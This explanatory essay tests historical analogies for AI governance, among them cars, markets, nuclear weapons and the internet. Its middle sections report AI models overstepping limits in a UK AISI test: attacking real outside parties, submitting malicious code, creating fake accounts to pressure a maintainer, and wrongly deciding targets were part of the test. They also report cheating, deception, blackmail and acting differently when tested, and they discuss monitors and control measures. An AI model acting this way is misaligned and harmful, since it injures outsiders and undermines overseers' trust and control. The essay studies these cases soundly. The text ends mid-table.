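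AI also spreads between countries with less delay than earlier technologies did. A new model becomes available in dozens of countries on the same day, so regulators can't study a country that is well ahead, as Colin Buchanan did in 1962. They may still learn from industries that are ahead, most obviously software, though a program is much easier to test than a medical diagnosis or a decision about someone's benefits.

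## What AI can do that a car cannot

A technology can spread faster than the car and still be the same kind of thing. Many people who reject the comparison have other differences in mind. AI systems can act without anyone directing each step. They sometimes pursue aims that nobody gave them, help to build their successors, and might do harm on a scale that leaves nobody able to learn from it.

A difference between two technologies weakens an analogy only if it affects something the conclusion depends on. The hopeful conclusion from road safety depends on drivers whom courts can punish, machines that stay much the same while regulators study them, and crashes that are common and small. AI may lack all of these. But some older technologies lacked them too, so AI's differences from the car don't show that it has no precedent.

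### Edgerton and the habit of overrating novelty

The historian David Edgerton gives a general reason to be suspicious of claims that a machine is unprecedented. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he argued that histories of technology concentrate on inventions and neglect what people used. Popular accounts of the German army in the Second World War feature its tanks, for example, but the army took more than 600,000 horses into the Soviet Union in 1941. Edgerton also thought that a technology's importance should depend on how much better it was than the next best alternative, and that this gap is often smaller than admirers suppose. People have repeatedly announced that a new machine, such as the aeroplane, would transform human affairs and even end war.

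Radiology fits this pattern so far. According to an article in Prospect, the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. It also has 55% more radiologists than it had when Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them.

But a poor record of such announcements doesn't prove that a particular one is false. In her reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, oliviahelens objects that this kind of reasoning, taken far enough, would rule out any change bigger than past ones. The history of bombing gives both sides some support. In August 1945 it was reasonable to describe the atomic bomb as a more efficient way of doing what air forces already did, since the fire raid on Tokyo that March had killed about as many people as the bomb on Hiroshima. Nine years later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about a thousand times as powerful. Edgerton's questions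 are worth asking about AI as it is now, but the answers may change.

### Acting without a driver

A car needs a driver, and much of road safety law relies on this. Licences, speed limits and drink-driving laws work by influencing the driver. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps and chooses the steps itself. If one of those steps is harmful, there may be no person who chose it.

An AI agent can try things that neither its maker nor its user thought of, though the problem of controlling it is not entirely new. The horses that cars replaced could bolt or kick, and people managed them for thousands of years through breeding, training and harness without fully understanding them. But a horse can do only a few kinds of damage. Software has also escaped its author's control before. In 1988 an American student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer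 and spread much faster than he had intended, although it could do only what he had written.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity challenge when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it and found that no real-world harm had resulted.

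The test differed considerably from ordinary use because AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs. The behaviour was therefore not a one-off, but 21% is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave in an office. Anthropic nevertheless called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

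AISI then replayed the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

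These findings weaken the comparison with drivers. A road sign helps because most drivers who understand it obey it. If an AI system can answer a question about a rule correctly and then break the rule, testing what it understands is not enough. A written driving test would likewise be nearly useless if passing it had no connection with how people drove.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems, partly because of human error. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. That suggests such incidents are rare, although Claude did much of the reading, and an earlier, narrower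 search had missed one of the four.

Anthropic wrote to Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from the letter, according to a list of criticisms in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The misconfiguration explains a good deal when testers have told a model that nothing it can reach is real, but it can't explain AISI's replays, in which testers told the model the opposite.

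### Aims that nobody chose

When a car is dangerous, the cause is usually the driver, the road or a faulty part. Engineers can test brakes on a track and expect them to work in much the same way on a public road. Tests of a misaligned AI system would be less reliable, because a system with aims of its own might behave well only while doing so served those aims.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for taking this seriously. He describes training a model as closer to growing something than to building it, and lists behaviours that companies have already seen in tests, including flattery, deception, blackmail and cheating. In one experiment, both the fault and its repair were unlike any in a car. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other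 ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic fixed this by telling Claude that it was welcome to cheat, because doing so would help the researchers understand the tasks.

Amodei argues that AI models behave in many strange ways, that some of this behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that it will matter more as models become more capable. He thinks the tests have refuted those who say that a trained model, like a robot vacuum cleaner, has nowhere to get a harmful impulse from. But his claim is more modest than the argument that capable AI will inevitably seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He objects that this argument assumes a model with one narrow goal, whereas real models seem to pick up a mixture of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from.

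Critics say that researchers produce such behaviour by setting traps for the model. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody notices until afterwards. His reply is plausible but hard to disprove, and he runs a company that sells itself partly on safety. The AISI incident is more persuasive than the laboratory experiments, because the testers were trying to measure hacking skill and hadn't set out to tempt the model into attacking outsiders.

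The best precedent for a machine that behaves well only under test is a car. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its safety tests as tests. A test model behaved worse when researchers altered its inner workings so that it treated the situation as real.

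Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests and cut emissions only during them, whereas an AI model could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust fumes on ordinary roads, and AI companies can likewise monitor how models behave in ordinary use. This works for faults that show up often and do little damage each time, but it would be a bad way to find out whether a model would do something catastrophic.

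### Markets, bureaucracies and large models

Markets and bureaucracies may be better precedents for AI than cars. People have lived with both for centuries, and both can produce results that nobody chose. Market forces closed the high street although no shopper wanted it to close, and Indiana's welfare office kept rejecting applicants for missing paperwork although the programme existed to help them.

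*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that a large model is a new way for people to use information that others have gathered, like print, markets and bureaucracies, rather than an intelligent agent. A price reduces an enormous amount of knowledge about who wants what to a single number, which is useful but leaves a lot out. A large model similarly makes an imperfect summary of a vast body of text, and can rearrange it on request. In the paper's example, somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants.

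This argument for continuity doesn't support the comparison with cars. Farrell and colleagues expect AI's effects to differ markedly from those of steam or electricity, and they think their view implies a larger potential impact for AI. It also draws attention to other questions. People worried about misinformation in print and on television, and about bureaucracies making everyone fit the same categories. Writers and publishers have always needed each other while disagreeing about money, much as websites and Google do now.

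The history of these systems is moderately encouraging. Editors and libel law restrained print, and deposit insurance made banking less prone to panics. Each took a long campaign to establish and needed constant revision. They also sometimes failed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key numbers that looked healthy and paid little attention to housing, where trouble was building.

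In early 2025, Farrell and colleagues claimed that large models are fundamentally different from agents. That claim is now harder to defend, because companies use these models as agents for long tasks. Mythos 5 may only have been reproducing patterns from human writing about hacking, as someone who holds their view could argue, but the maintainer of the software project would have received the same malicious code either way.

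More fundamentally, markets and bureaucracies differ from AI because they consist of people. Clerks can leak a document or refuse an order, and traders can lose their nerve. This has often limited the harm a bad system could do, but the limit would be weaker if AI took over most of these roles, as the gradual disempowerment argument supposes.

### Control without trust

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will become much more capable, but think that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that the idea of superintelligence confuses capability with power. In their view, people became powerful by using tools, not because their brains improved, and AI is another tool that adds to what people can do. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of many people's jobs.

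If a person had to approve every action an AI takes, either the person would start approving actions without checking them or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor. Engineers already use many methods on other machines that fall between this and relying on giving a model the right values. Monitoring and auditing help people notice trouble. Circuit breakers stop a system when something goes wrong, and "least privilege" gives it only the access its task requires. For some programs, engineers can even prove mathematically that the software meets its specification.

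The AISI incident partly supports them. If the test had run without internet access, Mythos 5 would not have reached anyone outside it, even if the model was just as badly aligned. AISI has since stopped giving models open internet access by default in such tests, a change that required no theory of the model's aims.

According to Anthropic, a system that checks its agents' actions in advance blocked about one in every 47,000 in August 2026. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People look at roughly the 50 most urgent, and AI handles the rest of the checking. This is a form of control, but it depends heavily on the monitoring software being reliable.

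The AI Futures Project disputes that control can be enough without alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to control AI because badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. Oliviahelens answers that firms in a race may accept mistakes to move faster, and that a single failure could be enough to cause serious harm. The harm may also fall mostly on outsiders, as it did with leaded petrol, and firms have much less reason to prevent that than to prevent errors that lose them money.

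Oliviahelens also cites chess. Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer playing together would beat a computer alone, but by about 2013 the person had stopped adding anything. She expects the same to happen to people working with AI generally. However, someone who can't improve a chess program's moves can still control it by deciding when it plays and switching it off. Being unable to contribute does make control harder, because the person has less idea whether an unusual move is brilliant or a mistake. In chess the result settles that within hours, but with a company's strategy or a new drug it may take years.

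### Helping to build the next model

A car cannot design another car, but some older technologies have helped to make their successors. Engineers used lathes to make the parts for more accurate lathes, and they have long designed computer chips with software that runs on earlier chips. These feedback loops sped up progress for decades without getting out of control, because people still had to do the slow steps between generations.

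If AI took over those steps too, regulators would find it harder to catch up than they did with cars. Crash researchers could apply what they learned from one year's cars to the next year's because the cars changed little. If a new AI model arrives every few months and differs greatly from the last, evidence about the old model is out of date by the time anyone has collected it.

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate was for August, and the February figure was under 1%. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic used a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, which resembles the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. "Leads" means roughly that AI does most of a task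 from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but took a substantial part in more than 90% of it.

Anthropic drew the tasks from its own records, and Claude did the rating, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The rise from under 1% is harder to dismiss, unless the ratings became much more generous in six months.

Even if the 26% is right, the direct effect on speed could be modest. Suppose the steps of a project must happen one after another, and AI does some share of them instantly. The remaining steps take as long as before, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − share).

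| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Real projects can be slower than this, because AI doesn't work instantly and experiments need computing time however clever the researcher is, or faster, because AI also speeds up work that people still lead. The table mainly shows that most of the acceleration would come near the end, when little is left for people to do. A modest effect so far is therefore poor evidence that the effect will stay modest. Amodei thinks AI may be only a year or two from building its successor on its own, though he says it could take longer.

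Outside evaluators have found this hard to judge. In June METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. On one open-ended task, the model chose poor measures of success. By November METR was less comfortable. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

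### Harm that leaves no second try

Societies could learn from road crashes because each one was small. The worry about AI is that one failure could be so large or lasting that societies could not learn this way.

Chemicals called CFCs came part of the way towards that. Thomas Midgley, who put lead in petrol, also led the team that developed them as refrigerants around 1930. They seemed safe because they weren't flammable or poisonous. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift upwards and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs. Some of these chemicals stay in the air for about a century, so scientists don't expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover fully until the 2060s.

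This success also involved luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought that if manufacturers had happened to choose bromine compounds, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in every season, during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

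Nuclear weapons are the closer precedent for a disaster that allows no second try. No country has used one in war since 1945, but that record is weaker evidence than people sometimes suggest that humanity can live with dangerous technology. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would have been about 45% (0.99⁸⁰). A long period without a catastrophe therefore does not rule out a risk that nobody would knowingly accept, whereas safety officials can learn a lot from a single year of road accidents.

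The most concrete way AI could lead to such a disaster is through people misusing it, without a model acting on its own. Amodei worries most about biological weapons. He argues that the few people skilled enough to make one have mostly had careers and other reasons not to, while those who might want to have lacked the skill, which AI could supply. He says that by mid-2025 Anthropic's tests suggested its models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. The chance could still be very small, and Amodei acknowledges that few violent people would have the patience for months of laboratory work. He thinks this is weak protection, because it would only have to fail once for a disaster to happen.

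A robber's getaway car makes one robbery easier, and the police can respond afterwards. If someone used AI to create a contagious disease, it would spread while governments were still organising a response, so the older comparison with misuse of cars fails in this case.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences that work whoever the attacker is and whatever tools they used. Current defences could be much stronger. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make genetic material to order fulfilled a request containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. Screening such orders would help even if AI stopped improving. But Amodei expects less from defences after an attack has begun, because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organise vaccines and treatment.

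Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures could do lasting damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Confining powerful AI to a few approved organisations, for example, would concentrate power and create a single point of failure. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to be careful about some remedies as well as about AI. The two dangers aren't equal, though, because people can repeal a bad law more easily than they can end a pandemic.

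### Why a low risk may not stay low

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. The company argued that its models were unlikely to be good at doing harm unnoticed, that the bad tendencies it knew about were unlikely to cause much damage, that severe unknown ones were improbable, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of what remained.

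Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not find the safeguards or the alignment training convincing. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

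A car with bad brakes is fairly safe at 4 miles an hour. At 40 it carries a hundred times as much energy, and its good record at 4 is no evidence that the brakes work. Likewise, if a model hasn't caused a disaster only because it wasn't capable of causing one, its record is no evidence that it would be safe if it were more capable.

Some invented numbers show how the risk depends on capability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's models have a serious hidden flaw, a 1% chance that models with such a flaw could cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall chance is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. If the next generation is more capable, so that the 1% rises to 50% and nothing else changes, the overall chance becomes 1 in 40. To get back to 1 in 2,000, the company would need improvements in alignment and safeguards that together cut the risk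 by a factor of 50.

The other figures might well change too. Better models can also make better monitors, and AISI found that newer Claude models attacked outsiders less often in its replays. But those models also said more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to tell whether they had improved or become better at spotting tests. A more capable model may be harder to evaluate, whereas a faster engine doesn't make a car's brakes harder to inspect. Anthropic lists this difficulty among the limitations of its report, along with the possibility that capabilities will change suddenly as models grow.

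Capability is also hard for outsiders to measure. METR acknowledged in June that its tasks were too few and too easy to set an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, so it had to rely partly on trends and on information from Anthropic. The reassurance therefore rests mainly on capability, which is rising and which evaluators can't easily bound.

Some people doubt that METR is independent enough to provide reassurance. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) notes that METR shares a building with staff from AI companies and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, though it removed nothing from it. This resembles Ethyl's power to edit the Bureau of Mines' study of leaded petrol, with the important difference that METR disclosed the arrangement and still published criticism. The limits were more serious in November.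 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to protect secrets that could help its competitors. It adds that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation, and outside researchers can't now check the evaluators' reading of it.

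## How comparisons shape AI policy and how to check them

When nobody can measure a technology's risks well, policymakers tend to start from something they already know how to regulate. A minister who thinks of AI as a consumer product will look to safety standards, and one who thinks of it as a weapon will look to treaties. Such a comparison saves a lot of work because it comes with a remedy, but if the comparison is poor, the remedy may not suit AI.

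### From the engineer to the judge

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, the researcher Matthijs Maas describes five stages at which a comparison can affect what happens to a technology:

1. **Innovation.** Describing electric vehicles as a "computer on wheels" apparently helped to keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its electric car, the EV1.
2. **Research on effects.** Legal scholars who compared software code with legal text began to study what code does to people, as well as how it works.
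3. **The agenda.** Campaigners won bans on landmines and blinding lasers partly by describing the injuries. The same approach has worked less well against "killer robots".
4. **Policymaking.** If officials call AI a product, product safety law seems to fit it. But that law may miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a model, and damage to people's rights that doesn't look like harm to a consumer.
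5. **Legislation and the courts.** People suing the makers of image generators called the software a "collage tool" that stores compressed copies of artists' work. Others preferred to call it an "art inspector" that only takes measurements, which would make a finding of copyright infringement less likely.

Courts openly rely on analogy. Section 230, an American law passed in 1996, protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* explains that a chatbot's maker would probably share that protection if judges likened the chatbot to a search engine, but could be liable for what the chatbot wrote if they treated it as a creator of content.

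Maas also lists 55 comparisons for AI, grouped by what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (autocomplete), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what they use it for (a weapon, a therapist) and what side effects it has (a pollutant). The motor car isn't on the list. The nearest entry is the internal combustion engine, which Maas puts with fire and electricity because all three have uses everywhere. But Alan Dix's point about people without cars belongs under a different entry, "driver of structural incentive shifts", which draws attention to lock-in. So two advisers could both compare AI with motoring and still point a minister to different problems.

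It is hard to tell from history how much the choice of words affects policy. For over a decade the American military called the internet "cyberspace" and treated it as a domain of conflict like land or sea. Maas thinks this helped to expand the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. Perhaps it did, but armed forces that depended on computer networks would probably have set up something similar whatever the internet was called. People may also pick a metaphor to suit an opinion they already hold. According to *From tools to thieves* (2025), many people see AI as a threat to their livelihoods and may therefore want restrictions on it, which would give them a reason to call it a thief.

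### Crime as a beast or a virus

An experiment can test whether a metaphor changes people's opinions or only reflects them. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were identical. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the "beast" group suggested enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of the "virus" group. The rest mostly suggested reforms such as better schools. Only 3% of the students said the metaphor had influenced them.

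In a second version the two reports differed by a single word, and the gap was almost as large. The metaphor had no effect when Thibodeau and Boroditsky moved it to the last sentence, which suggests that it works by changing how people interpret what they read afterwards. They found an effect again in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), where people chose from a list of solutions instead of proposing their own.

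Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments that included a neutral version ("crime is a problem") and found no effect of the metaphors. In the first two experiments, participants wanted more enforcement after reading about crime than before, whichever version they read. The fourth had 1,026 participants, enough to have a good chance of detecting even a small effect.

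The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). One of the listed solutions was a neighbourhood watch scheme, which people rated as slightly closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform by 2014. When they reclassified it, a small effect appeared in the data from the fourth experiment. Reclassifying answers after seeing the results is risky, even for a good reason, so their new experiment, which left out the neighbourhood watch option, is better evidence.

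| Experiment | Answers counted | Chose enforcement after "beast" | After "virus" | Effect size (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 455 | 74% | 56% | 0.18 |
| 2011, one word | 246 | 71% | 54% | 0.16 |
| 2015, one word, two options | 521 | 61% | 53% | 0.09 |

(Cohen's *w* measures how strongly two things go together. By convention 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium.)

A German replication by Christmann and Göhring (2016), *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, was inconclusive. They found an effect among 115 people, but only with a one-tailed test, and the effect was no longer significant when they counted mixed answers as the original study had.

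In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2015 experiment, being a Democrat or a Republican made a difference of 22 percentage points and the metaphor made a difference of 8. In 2011 they had written that the metaphor made more difference than party. A single word probably has a small effect on some people and none on most. Experiments on political metaphors generally find larger effects when the comparison shapes the whole argument, as it does when someone proposes an atomic energy agency for AI.

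LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes a survey experiment in which American state legislators found narratives about AI as persuasive as expert information. Advocates know that stories persuade, and some test their wording in advance. The research for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) involved 8,255 Americans, and the institute's staff considered metaphors among the possible wordings.

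### Four technologies and when each one fits

By 2023 people were proposing several policies for AI borrowed from other technologies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published a statement calling for openness. Others wanted a pause like the one genetic engineers had once agreed to. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for RAND, examined four technologies because influential people were already comparing AI to them.

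Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than many people had feared. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, and South Africa gave its weapons up. Governments failed to keep the knowledge secret, so they concentrated on materials that inspectors could track, such as uranium and plutonium.

The American government paid for the early research on the internet, then left private organisations to run the network and set its standards. Vermeer thinks this may be the best case for industry leading a partnership with government. But hardly anyone saw the early internet as a danger to life, whereas people have worried about AI's dangers from the beginning.

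He uses encryption as a cautionary example. The United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export until the late 1990s. Foreigners who really wanted it got it anyway, American software firms probably lost sales, and the deliberately weak versions made for export left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023.

Genetic engineers did better, at least at first. In the early 1970s they voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for resuming them. The system failed in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from embryos whose genes he had edited in breach of his country's regulations.

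Vermeer then asks what AI would have to be like for each model to suit it:

| Model | When it fits AI |
|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | The risks are serious, AI takes large resources to build, and inspectors can monitor something physical |
| The internet | The risks are minimal |
| Genetic engineering | The risks are serious, but many people can build AI cheaply |
| Encryption | A warning against relying on control of software in that last situation |

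Asking what an AI model costs to build and whether anyone could hide the computers is more useful than asking whether AI is "like" nuclear weapons, because people can investigate the first two questions. The answers may also differ between AI systems. The largest models need data centres that are hard to conceal, but once a company lets people download a model, anyone can copy it as easily as encryption software. A government might well need two of Vermeer's governance models at once to deal with both cases.

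His scheme can't settle how serious the risks are, however, which is what people mostly disagree about. Someone who thinks AI is harmless will pick the internet from the table, while someone who thinks it could kill millions will pick nuclear technology or genetic engineering.

The lessons drawn from a case also depend on what it includes. Vermeer lists genetic engineering as having no military use because he deliberately excludes biological weapons. He mentions that five Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference and joined the consensus, but at about that time the Soviet Union was setting up a huge secret biological weapons programme, which went on to use genetic engineering. Scientists who share norms can make a safety agreement work among themselves, but it won't bind a government that has decided to cheat. If AI's military uses matter, the Soviet programme is a more relevant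 precedent than the agreement at Asilomar.

### What the nuclear comparison is good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Some study the years around the first atomic bomb, when scientists could foresee later developments. Others cover rivalry between states, international institutions, or domestic safety rules, such as the special liability and insurance laws for nuclear power stations.

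Critics of comparing AI with nuclear weapons often point out that people use AI throughout the economy, that it is mostly software, that private companies lead its development, and that nothing like Hiroshima has made governments agree about the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the critics have misunderstood what the comparison is for. Most of the works she reviewed don't simply copy a nuclear policy. She identifies three other uses for the comparison, none of which requires AI to closely resemble a bomb.

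One way comparisons shape AI policy is by supplying concepts. Under the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this idea into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each country holds back from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals could sabotage the project. The adaptation at least makes clear that each side would need to know when the other was getting close. Progress inside a data centre is much harder to see than a missile launch.

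Comparisons can also help policymakers learn from failure. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Benjamin Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes that a country can't expect its rivals to accept an AI agreement that locks in its own lead. This is a good use of history because the lesson depends on how rivals behave and little on the properties of uranium.

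Hatz's third use is to make ambitious ideas respectable. Serious people once proposed giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities, so it isn't absurd to discuss doing the same for AI. That is a fair reason to discuss it, but the nuclear monopoly was never created, so it provides no evidence that an AI version would work.

Hatz's sample probably makes the comparison look more useful than it is. She included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations for AI. A scholar who studied nuclear history and found nothing useful for AI in it would be unlikely to write such a paper.

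Some of the 43 works acknowledge where the comparison fails. Girish Sastry and colleagues, for example, propose controlling advanced chips roughly as governments control uranium. They point out that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that publishing a finished model for anyone to copy has no nuclear equivalent.

### The printing press and the unregulated internet

Most advice about AI is too recent to judge, but some advice about the internet is old enough. In *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (1998), James Dewar of RAND compared networked computers with printing. Printing helped bring about the Reformation and the scientific revolution, neither of which Gutenberg intended, and its effects took a very long time to appear. Dewar expected the internet to be similar. He also argued that societies that had regulated the printing press were worse off than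 those that had not, so he recommended leaving the internet unregulated and taking a more experimental approach to information policy.

His forecast has held up well. The internet's effects took decades to emerge, and many were surprises. Detailed rules written in 1998 would also have focused on the wrong things, since Facebook didn't exist until 2004. The private organisations that ran the network's technical standards did a good job.

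The advice to leave it unregulated looks worse. The United States roughly followed that advice for social media, because Section 230 shielded companies from most lawsuits over what their users posted. In 2018 United Nations investigators reported that people had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. Billions of people were using these services by the time the European Union passed its main law on online platforms in 2022 and Britain passed its own in 2023. This is another example of the Collingridge dilemma, which Vermeer illustrates with the internet.

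Dewar's reasoning also had a gap, because if unintended consequences will dominate, that is as much a reason to worry about leaving a technology alone as about regulating it. His claim that societies suffered when they regulated printing also needed qualifying. English printers needed a licence for much of the seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton's *Principia* carries one, signed by Samuel Pepys. China has censored its internet heavily and still produced some of the world's largest internet companies, though its citizens have lost freedom as a result. Whether regulated societies suffer depends on what they regulate and what one counts as suffering.

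His second recommendation has held up much better. Governments that try out a rule, watch for side effects and then revise it don't have to know in advance how a technology will turn out.

### How the choice of dates decides the lesson

Think tanks that favour light regulation still cite the early internet, as Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute did in *What Might Good AI Policy Look Like?* (2023). The internet supports her case well if the example covers only the years up to about 2005, with cheap communication and thriving new businesses, but it is much less reassuring if the example starts with social media in 2010.

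Arguments about jobs have the same weakness. In *Understanding the impact of automation on workers, jobs, and wages* (2022), for the Brookings Institution, Harry Holzer argued that automation often creates as many jobs as it destroys in the long run. Machines make goods cheaper, which leaves people money to spend on other things, but the workers the machines replace can lose badly. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson are gloomier in *Power and Progress* (2023), stressing how long British workers waited to benefit from the Industrial Revolution and how much they had to organise to get their share.

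The economic historian Robert Allen's estimates for Britain, in *Engels' Pause* (2009), can support either side:

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |
| 1780–1900 (the two combined) | 177% | 150% |

An optimist can quote the bottom row and a pessimist the top one, and both will have their facts right. Things worked out for the country in the end, but too late for someone who was 20 in 1780, who would have been 80 by the time wages began to catch up. A writer who uses the Industrial Revolution to reassure people about AI should say how long they might have to wait, and what finally raised wages.

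The choice of technology can determine the lesson, just as the choice of dates can. The European *Late Lessons* reports consist mostly of warnings that governments regretted ignoring. A collection of forgotten panics about novels, bicycles and comic books would make every warning seem foolish.

### A way to check a comparison

Maas suggests asking which features of AI a metaphor emphasises, which it hides, what other metaphors were available, and which policies each would favour. These questions help readers spot a slanted comparison, but not judge whether its prediction is likely to come true, because a slanted comparison can still be correct.

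In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught American officials how to use history, offered a more practical method. They advised officials to sort the facts of the present situation into known, unclear and presumed before considering any precedent. When a precedent comes to mind, officials should list how it resembles the present and how it differs. Writing all this down makes them less likely to fill gaps in their knowledge with details from a vivid memory.

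One of Neustadt and May's cases was the swine flu alarm of 1976. A soldier had died at Fort Dix in New Jersey, the virus seemed to be related to the one that caused the deadly 1918 epidemic, and the government set out to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people got the vaccine, and the epidemic never came. At an early meeting, Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, had asked what evidence would persuade the experts to stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone. Nobody pursued the question. Neustadt and May recommended asking it routinely, since people who can't say what would change their minds are probably relying on a presumption.

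Lists of likenesses have a weakness, which is that a long one looks impressive even when nothing on it matters. Four further questions help with that:

- What caused the outcome in the old case?
- Is that cause present now?
- Which other cases has the comparison left out?
- What would count against it?

The first two do most of the work, because they test the link on which the analogy depends.

### "AI needs seat belts"

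People who say this usually mean that governments should make AI companies fit safety features, as they did with car makers.

| | What belongs there |
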